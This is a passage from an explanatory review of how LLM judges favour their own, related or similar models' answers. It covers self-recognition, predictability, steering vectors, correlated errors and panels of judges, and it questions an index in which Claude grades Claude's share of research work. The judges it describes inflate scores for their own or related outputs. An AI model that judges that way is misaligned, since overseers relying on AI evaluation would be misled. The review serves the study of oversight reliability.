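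The control explains much of the difference. Qwen2.5 0.5B chose its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, so it was practically guessing. If the gold judges gave a judge's own answers a win rate of 8%, a judge that guessed at random would give them 50% and get a DBG score of 42 points without any preference for itself. Larger judges guess less, so their DBG scores fall even though their excess over the control rises.

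The same problem affects the comparison of versions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 0.2 afterwards. The earlier version needed two worked examples to judge at all, so much of its score may reflect poor judging. The post-trained version scored 6.1 points in another pairing.

A comparison of three models built on Qwen2.5 32B gives no clear sign that reasoning helps or hurts. The ordinary assistant scored 2.6 points, a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.8, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.6. QwQ-32B had little room for a high score, because the gold judges already gave its answers 92.4% of the wins.

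Differences this small are hard to interpret because the gold judges make mistakes too. On 100 requests, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 66% against the 8-billion-parameter version, while people gave it 63%. That 3-point gap is about as large as the DBG scores of the larger judges.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality by comparing only answers with similar scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer in such pairs, then subtracted a baseline that excluded its own answers. More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and were sometimes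 more biased.

This result is consistent with the rising excess in the table, but the answers in each "equal" pair are only roughly equal. The two scorers differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. On pairs chosen to be difficult, the method's verdict on whether two answers were equal matched that of human experts 79.8% of the time.

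The choice of measure can change how biased a judge appears. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examined medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The bias was not larger in models that wrote better answers. Two other measures, based on raw scores and on how often a judge's own answer won, gave different results for the same judges.

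Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, using the majority verdict of five models as the standard. GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points, which could change its place in a ranking of leading models. Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overrate its own answers than to overrate answers from unrelated models. Judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy.

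Open-ended studies can therefore show that a judge rates its own answers higher than other judges do, but not that the judge is wrong. GPT-5 might favour its own way of talking to patients, or the five models might undervalue it. A panel of human experts would be a more independent standard.

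## Whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it

Some large judges are more likely to choose the worse answer when they wrote it than when another model did. A judge may favour its own answer because it can tell its own text from text by others, an ability called *self-recognition*. Or it may favour a certain kind of text, whoever wrote it, and its own answers happen to be of that kind. Hiding authorship would help only if self-recognition is the cause.

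### The recognition hypothesis

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested the first explanation on news summaries. The researchers took 1,000 articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised the same articles. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model which summary it had written and which was better. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

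Their argument has three steps:

1. **Models can recognise their own summaries.** Without extra training, all three models were right more than half the time, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from people's but not from those of the two GPT models.
2. **Fine-tuning changes this ability.** After further training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were both right more than 90% of the time. Training on one dataset also improved recognition on the other.
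3. **Self-preference moves with recognition.** Across the fine-tuned versions, the score for recognising their own summaries and the score for preferring them rose together, roughly in a straight line.

As controls, the researchers trained versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. They trained others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All of these models fell on the same line.

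### How far the experiment shows a cause

The experiment is stronger than a comparison of different models, because the researchers changed how well a single model recognised its own text and found that its preference for that text changed too. They also tested whether the training had simply made the models write better summaries, which would justify a stronger preference, but evaluators slightly preferred the original models' summaries.

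However, for both the recognition and preference questions, the model sees two summaries and answers "1" or "2". A model trained to pick its own summary for one question may carry that response over to the other. The control models' results are consistent with this explanation. A model that picks the longer summary for both questions gets the same score on both measures. A model that always answers "1" scores 50% on both, because the researchers average the results over both orders of the summaries. Both models would fall on the line even if recognition had no effect on preference.

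St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, partly answer this objection. They trained three models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers from many models on AlpacaEval, a task unlike the training questions. Even on this task, the training could increase a model's preference for its own answers. Recognition training can therefore produce self-preference, but a judge without such training may favour its own answers for other reasons.

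Panickssery and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no independent measure of which summary was better. Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the comparison with untrained models, using GPT-5 to choose the better summary. When their own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still chose it with an average probability of 47% to 50%. When another model's losing summary took its place, they chose that summary with a probability 18 to 23 percentage points higher. Each comparison covers only 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5 may have made some wrong choices. Still, the results give no sign that the untrained GPT models favoured their own worse summaries more than those of other models, so there is little favouritism for recognition to explain.

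### The predictability explanation

The main rival explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model assigns to token i given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The perplexity is 2 if the model assigns every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it assigns every token a probability of one tenth. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it.

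In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) studied eight models using answer pairs and human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with the human vote on 94.5% of pairs where people preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% where they preferred the other one.

The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Most of the six models they could test favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. People may also find predictable text clearer, so a model's preference counts as a bias only to the extent that it exceeds the human one.

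### Telling the two explanations apart

A useful test is to compare a judge's own answers with other models' answers that have the same perplexity for that judge. The judge should still favour its own answers if recognition matters, but should favour both equally if predictability is the whole cause.

Wataoka and colleagues made this comparison and found no clear difference for four of the six models. This supports predictability as the explanation, but the test left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models that recognition was most likely to affect, because the researchers couldn't obtain their perplexities. The six models tested had only 7 to 13 billion parameters. If they could barely recognise their own text, recognition could hardly have influenced their verdicts.

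Pombal and colleagues repeated the test with nine newer open models. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs (those with the lowest perplexity), the models' self-preference ratio, where 1 means none, was 1.48 for programs but only 1.03 for medical conversations. Predictability therefore doesn't seem to explain all the self-preference on programs. However, a quarter of the outputs is a broad group, and the judges' own programs may still have been the most predictable in it.

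They also asked each judge whether it had written each output. Self-preference was stronger on outputs that the judge recognised as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 for programs. But if a judge tends to claim text that it considers good, it will also be more likely to claim a program that it wrongly believes to be correct. Recognition and self-preference would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

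Another test changes only the stated author of a text, so the text's predictability barely changes. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on XSUM summaries, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. Swapping labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or on Llama 2. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also reports that scores for identical material changed with the label.

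These results show that telling a judge who wrote an answer can influence its judgement, but they don't show that authorship has the same effect when the answer is unlabelled. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model had written each medical answer reduced self-preference by about 8%, although the recognition hypothesis predicts an increase. Hiding the names would therefore have done little to make those judges fairer.

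Predictability alone also does not explain which texts a model claims to have written. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various short texts, using about 30 summaries per condition. The model claimed its own one-sentence news summaries with a probability of 85% to 88%. It almost never claimed well-known passages such as the Declaration of Independence, although they were very easy for it to predict.

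Predictability may still be one cue a model uses to recognise its own text. G. also had the model write summaries in 22 roles. Under its normal settings, the model claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 89%, and the pirate's with a probability of only 5%. The more uncertain the model was about a text compared with the role that wrote it, the less often it claimed the text (correlation −0.81). If models recognise their own writing partly because it is predictable, the two explanations overlap, and matching answers for perplexity would also remove some of the recognition.

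### Rewording the answers

If judges prefer their own answers because they recognise them, disguising those answers should reduce the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with five judges on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer was a chosen option with a short explanation. In pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, judges were more likely to prefer it when they also identified it as theirs (correlation 0.63).

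The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. Both recognition and harmful self-preference fell, and human raters confirmed in 500 comparisons that the answers' quality had not changed. The swaps affected a judge's verdicts more when it had written the altered answer than when it judged the same pair having written neither answer.

Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence for recognition, but the judge could instead be favouring text it finds predictable. Replacing a model's chosen word with a synonym makes the text less predictable, especially to the model that wrote it. They took the idea from methods that detect a model's text by how much its perplexity changes after small edits. They also measured the benefit in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, and the same edits could make the judge less likely to choose its own answer when it is right.

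A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, recognition and harmful self-preference both rose, even though both explanations were now in the judge's own style, which should have removed the stylistic cues. Mahbub and Feng explain that with the style the same, the judge chose the answer it agreed with.

A judge that mistakes a wrong option for the right one will prefer an answer that gives it, even without information about who wrote the answer. Changing that verdict would require correcting the judge's mistake, which hiding authorship does not do.

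Mahbub and Feng separated the effect of style from that of belief by swapping the explanations, so that the judge's wrong option came with its competitor's explanation and the competitor's right option came with the judge's. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the right option after the swap, so style still influenced them, although the test doesn't show whether they recognised their own style or just found it easy to predict.

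The control that Roytburg and colleagues used on summaries also reduces judges' preference for their own answers on the same reading questions. Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers only 6.5 points more often than other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose their own wrong answers less often than other models'.

### Changing the judge from inside

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour with a *steering vector*, a pattern they add to its internal activity while it runs. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work that found such a vector for self-recognition in Llama 3 8B. Adding it could make the model claim or deny having written a text, regardless of who had written it.

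In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made vectors for self-preference itself. Llama 3.1 8B compared its XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided by majority vote which was better. The researchers made one kind of vector from the average difference in activity between unbiased and biased verdicts, and found the other by optimisation. They made each kind both from prompts that hid which model wrote each summary and from prompts that labelled the writer.

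The table shows how many of the judge's original verdicts each method changed. An ideal method would change all the verdicts in the first column and none in the other two.

| Method | Unjustified self-preference | Justified self-preference | Correct votes for the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about the bias in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Difference vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
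| Difference vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |

The difference vectors mostly made the judge reject its own summaries, good or bad. Barzdukas and colleagues emphasise the 97%, but the vectors' scores are close to the 100%, 100% and 0% that a judge would get by always voting against itself. Fine-tuning corrected only about half of the unjustified verdicts but left most of the correct ones unchanged, so it may be the more useful method.

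The experiment shows that researchers can steer a judge away from its own summaries, but it doesn't show why the judge had favoured them. A more direct test would be to weaken the self-recognition vector and measure whether unjustified self-preference falls while justified self-preference stays the same.

### Recognition in a pair and in a single text

Models' recognition of their own text is easier to demonstrate with a pair of texts than with one. When Panickssery and colleagues showed their models one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart with any real accuracy, and it rarely labelled a summary as its own, even when it was. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to label every summary as their own.

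A model asked to pick its own text from a pair can also succeed without recognising anything. If a strong model always claims the better text as its own, it will almost always be right when the other text comes from a weak model and almost always wrong when it comes from a model stronger than itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues in which models chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. A separate study by Laine and colleagues found that some models recognised their own text at rates clearly above chance.

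St. Amand and colleagues explain much of this disagreement. They tested how well up to 21 models recognised their own text in summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and code, and compared the results with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. Models nearly always identified their own text when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. When models were shown pairs of texts, their answers to "which did you write?" closely followed their answers to "which is better?"

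Quality doesn't explain everything, though, because at equal Arena ratings the fitted accuracy was still above chance for 21 of 23 model settings on pairs and 19 of 23 on single texts. But Arena ratings are averages, so one model could still be better on a particular task. When the researchers looked only at closely rated models, some remained above chance, but there were too few comparisons to be sure.

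*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest negative result on self-recognition. It showed ten models single texts of about 100 or 500 words and asked each model whether it had written them. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When they had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% to 11% of the time, no better than chance.

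On the longer texts, 97.7% of these guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of them. The models making the guesses associated good writing with the best-known developers. Some also lacked basic information about themselves. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the mistaken grounds that GPT-5 had not been released.

### Does recognition grow with capability?

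Newer models are much better at naming the source of a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked them to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, the models tested were right at most 35% of the time.

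The two results, a year apart, aren't directly comparable because Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked for the exact model, while the 98% is for naming the developer. Naming the developer is easier because a new model may have seen text by its predecessors in training. A Claude model that attributes a text to Anthropic hasn't necessarily distinguished its own writing from an older Claude's. Still, the negative result from 2025 may no longer apply to current models.

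Later models have become steadily better at a related skill, telling whether a person or an AI supplied a text's ideas and which of them supplied its wording. When Desai and colleagues tested this, GPT-4o got both right for 27% of texts, GPT-5.2 for 59% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated with a general index of capability at 0.94.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides less direct evidence about model size by measuring how uncertain models were about each next token while reading different texts. Models with about 2 billion parameters were no more certain when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. Larger models were more certain when reading their own, and the difference was greatest at about 70 billion parameters. The size groups contained different model families, so size may not be the only cause.

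The effect also depends on training after the initial text-prediction stage. Only the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B showed it, and in OLMo-3 32B it appeared with the first stage of assistant training and grew in later stages. But a model can show the effect without being able to say that it wrote the text. When G. and Lindsey asked models to report whether someone else had written the start of their reply, the models used a different internal mechanism from the one behind the effect.

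Recognition therefore probably improves with capability, but its effect on judging is less certain. The Qwen2.5 results fit the hypothesis that judges favour their own text because they recognise it, since larger judges had a greater excess preference for their own wrong answers. They also fit the explanation based on belief, since a larger model may hold its wrong beliefs more consistently. Desai and colleagues tested attribution but did not test whether models favour the answers they attribute to their own developer.

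In their results, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was usually mistaken for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models were usually mistaken for GPT. If a Claude judge favours text it takes for its own, it could also favour Kimi K3's answers.

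## Family preference and shared mistakes

Using a judge that wrote none of the answers avoids self-preference. But the judge may still favour answers from its own developer's other models over equally good answers from elsewhere, which is called *family preference*. It may also make the same mistakes as a model it is judging, even one from an unrelated developer, and so accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer.

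In the integer example, answer B gives 20 when the right count is 19. A judge with a family preference may count correctly and still score B too generously because a related model wrote it. A judge that shares B's error also counts 20, so it marks B right and A wrong, whoever wrote them. Correcting the scores for favouritism would help with the first judge but wouldn't fix the second judge's miscount.

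### Scores for related models

To detect family preference, researchers have to separate it from real differences in quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this with human scores. Nine GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models then judged all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained annotators also scored each answer. The researchers then fitted this regression:

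judge's score = α + δ + β · S + γ · (own answer) + λ · (relative's answer) + η + error

- S is the average human score, and β is how closely the judge follows it.
- α is a constant, δ is how generous the judge is in general, and η adjusts for the quality being scored.
- γ is the bonus that a judge gives its own answers, and λ is the bonus that judges of one family give their relatives' answers.

For example, if β is 0.8, λ is 0.05 and the other terms are zero, an answer with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.45 from a related judge and 0.40 from an unrelated one.

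The GPT and Claude judges gave models from their own families a scoring bonus, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both older Claude models. The researchers plot each family's bonus without giving numbers, but they say a 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the self-preference they measured. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so even a small bonus could change a ranking.

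The bonuses remained when the researchers controlled for length, removed the weakest models, or replaced the human scores with scores from another model family. But the human scores were noisy. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If one family's answers are better in ways the human scores don't reflect, the difference appears in the regression as favouritism.

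### The same answers before four judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing judges instead of candidates. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared every pair of the families' answers to 194 prompts in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts.

If favouritism is measured by how much more often a judge chooses its own family than the other candidates, the result mostly reflects how strong that family's answers are. By this measure Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, has a preference of 16.0 points, and Yi, whose answers were the weakest, has none (−0.4). The measure's correlation with the candidates' strength was 0.95.

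The researchers instead tested whether a family's answers do better with a related judge than with the other three. A strong candidate does well with all four judges, so its strength cancels out in this comparison. The table shows each family's average share of the vote.

| Candidate family | Related judge | Other three judges | Family preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
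| Qwen2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and together they give an overall preference of 6.7 points. On the pairs where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdict to the analysis barely changed the family effect.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, which ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 ways of running the analysis. One reason is that the judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The vote on those pairs was split evenly between the answers, which hides any family preference there. On pairs with stable verdicts, the preference was 21.1 points, but those pairs are not a representative sample.

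Family preference did not clearly differ between larger and smaller judges. The smaller model in each family showed a preference of 4.6 points and the larger 6.7, but the smaller models showed 6.6 in a second run that used fewer prompts and uncompressed weights. Both sizes judged the same answers, so some judges may have graded their own text, although the paper says that no judge does this in its design.

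Awuni and colleagues also found support for the predictability explanation of self-preference. Judges gave each token in a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other answers. Once the researchers accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, since related models may write text that is both easier for the judge to predict and better by its standards.

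Family preference can also affect a panel of judges. When one judge on the panel was related to one of the two candidates, 18.5% of results differed from those of a panel with one judge from each family. A balanced panel is therefore a reasonable precaution. But every judge in these two studies came out in 2024 or earlier, so the studies don't show how strong family preference is in current models.

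### Error consistency

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. *Error consistency*, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, corrects for this in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent.

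Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so c_exp is 0.82. If c_obs is actually 0.90, then

k = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

An observed overlap of 0.90 means that on 10 of every 100 questions, one model is right and the other is wrong. Each model makes 10 mistakes, for a total of 20. Ten of these are on questions the other model got right, so the remaining ten come from five questions that both got wrong. The two models therefore share half of their errors.

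If one of these models judges the other, 10 of every 100 answers it judges are wrong. The judge would itself get only one of those 10 questions wrong if the two models' mistakes were independent, but at an error consistency of 0.44 it gets five wrong.

### From error consistency to CAPA

A judge can get a question wrong and still reject another model's wrong answer. For example, a judge that wrongly counts 21 integers would still reject B's wrong answer of 20. Error consistency counts this as agreement because both models are wrong.

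Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure for multiple-choice questions that treats different wrong answers as disagreement. They call it CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are split 49–51 and 51–49 between two options count as similar, although their top choices differ. CAPA uses the formula for k with new definitions of its two parts:

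- c_obs = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)
- c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) · (1 − p̄₂) · (the average over questions of 1 / (n − 1))

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, p̄ is a model's average probability for the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last part of c_exp is the chance that two independent models pick the same wrong option.

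If the same two models, with 90% accuracy and five shared errors per 100 questions, answer four-option questions with complete certainty, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. If they choose the same wrong option on all five shared errors, c_obs is 0.90 and CAPA is 0.46. If they choose different wrong options every time, c_obs is 0.85 and CAPA is 0.20. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

### Judges give similar models higher scores

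Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

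Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The table shows the correlation between similarity and score after controlling for the candidates' accuracy.

| Judge family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
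|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.60 | 72B: 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.65 | 70B: 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 0.65 | 27B: 0.65 |

The later Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest correlation, 0.35. More capable judges therefore seem to depend less on similarity, though with only 39 candidates each correlation could easily be off by 0.1. The correlations also don't measure how many points similarity adds to a score.

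Goel and colleagues call this effect "affinity bias", but it could arise without favouritism. Suppose two candidates each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own. If one candidate gives the judge's answer on 70 questions and the other on 50, the judge scores them 70% and 50%. The judge applies the same rule to both, but its own mistakes give the first a higher score. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of these mistakes from a preference for a familiar style.

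*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model as the judge and treated its multiple-choice answers as the answer key for other models, so style could not affect the scores. This key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. In some cases, the overstatement was larger for models from the judge's own company.

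The second result matters when a judge is weaker than the candidate. If the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the candidate on 95, they can agree on at most 80 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The candidate then scores no more than 85%, even if the judge is unbiased. A judge that can check an answer without solving the problem could do better.

Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a model's labels for training. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion that had already been trained for the task. The larger models' average accuracy over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the smaller models' mistakes (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling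 for the accuracy gap).

### Do mistakes become more alike as models improve?

Goel and colleagues then looked at 130 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA similarity to models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

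Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

They also estimated what increases two models' agreement on errors. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less than expected if both models are very capable.

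There are several reasons to be cautious about this trend:

- The random baseline is too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance.
- Answer keys contain mistakes. If a key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, the best models may all give the same right answer and all be marked wrong. Those 3 questions are a small part of the errors of a model that scores 50%, but a large part for one that scores 90%.
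- CAPA also depends on confidence. Two identical copies of a model that always gives the right option 60%, and divides the rest evenly, would have a CAPA of zero. Similarity could therefore rise partly because better models are more certain. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
- The two studies are not fully independent, since both used data from Hugging Face's leaderboard.

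Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained the trend and found only a slight effect. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They don't claim to know the cause, and their evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions and open models from early 2025 or earlier.

A later paper, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compares forecasts by three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.82, and removing questions whose answers may have leaked into training made little difference. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This contrast may be exaggerated, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human range comes from earlier research on other forecasts. The three models are also too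 similar in ability to show whether the correlation grows with capability.

### Why more judges may not help

A developer might hope that a panel of judges would outvote any one judge's mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

For correlated mistakes, Yang and colleagues use a beta-binomial model. It assumes that some items are easier for all the judges than others, so each item has its own probability q that a judge gets it right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters

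α = p · s and β = (1 − p) · s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the accuracy of a single judge and ρ is the correlation between errors. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, α is 0.30 and β is 0.13. Most items then have q close to 0 or 1, so the judges tend to be all correct or all wrong on a given item.

| Judges that are right | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34.3% | 60.3% |
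| Two | 44.1% | 10.1% |
| One | 18.9% | 8.8% |
| None | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| Majority right | 78.4% | 70.4% |

The two extra judges add only 0.4 points. A unanimous verdict is also much less reassuring, because all three judges are wrong on about 21 items in 100 instead of 3.

Yang and colleagues tested this on LLMBar's misleading pairs, using juries made of repeated verdicts from one model. The error correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 points when errors were treated as independent, and by 0.8 points with the beta-binomial model.

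The published example is Qwen3 1.7B, which was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge is a poor test of voting because a majority of independent votes is less accurate than a single vote when each is right less than half the time. If this judge's votes were independent, its accuracy would fall to about 43% with five votes. The rise from one vote to five is eight pairs out of 419, so it could be chance.

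Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges made independent errors, though Yang and colleagues give no figures for them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this more fully. The nine judges came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct label.

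The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, well below the figures for repeated verdicts from one model. Mixing families therefore does make errors more independent, but not by enough. Kohli converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. At φ = 0.391, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many judges are used.

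The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for a panel whose judges made independent mistakes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their mistakes were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The judges still shared mistakes when they reasoned step by step, and better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

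Two points favour panels. First, nobody knows in advance which judge will be best, and the best one differed between datasets. A judge picked at random from the nine would score 67.5% on average, 4.5 points below the panel. Second, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. When 100 people split almost evenly on an item, nine models that choose the less popular label are not clearly wrong, and may be using a different definition of "contradiction".

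A panel of judges balanced across model families reduces family preference more effectively than it reduces shared mistakes. Judges from different families favour different candidates, so their preferences can cancel out, but a majority vote keeps any mistake that most of the judges make.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Both problems could affect an index that Anthropic published in September 2026, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude had not reached the highest level, full autonomy, in any area measured.

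According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had divided the work, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation.

Separating the two roles guards against some errors, but the grader may share the investigator's misunderstandings. If Claude overestimates how much of a task it did because the records leave out a person's contribution, another copy of Claude may make the same mistake. The grader might also favour Claude, although the studies of family preference tested judgements about the quality of answers, not about who did the work. Neither problem necessarily raises the figure, since Claude could also underrate its own role.

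The result depends on where the grader draws the line between levels. More than 90% of the work was at the level "collaborates" or higher, so over 64% was at "collaborates", just below "leads". If the grader mistakenly put work equal to a tenth of that share in "leads", the 26% would be too high by more than 6 points. That error could not explain the whole rise from under 1%, but a change in how the grader applied the scale between February and August could explain more of it.

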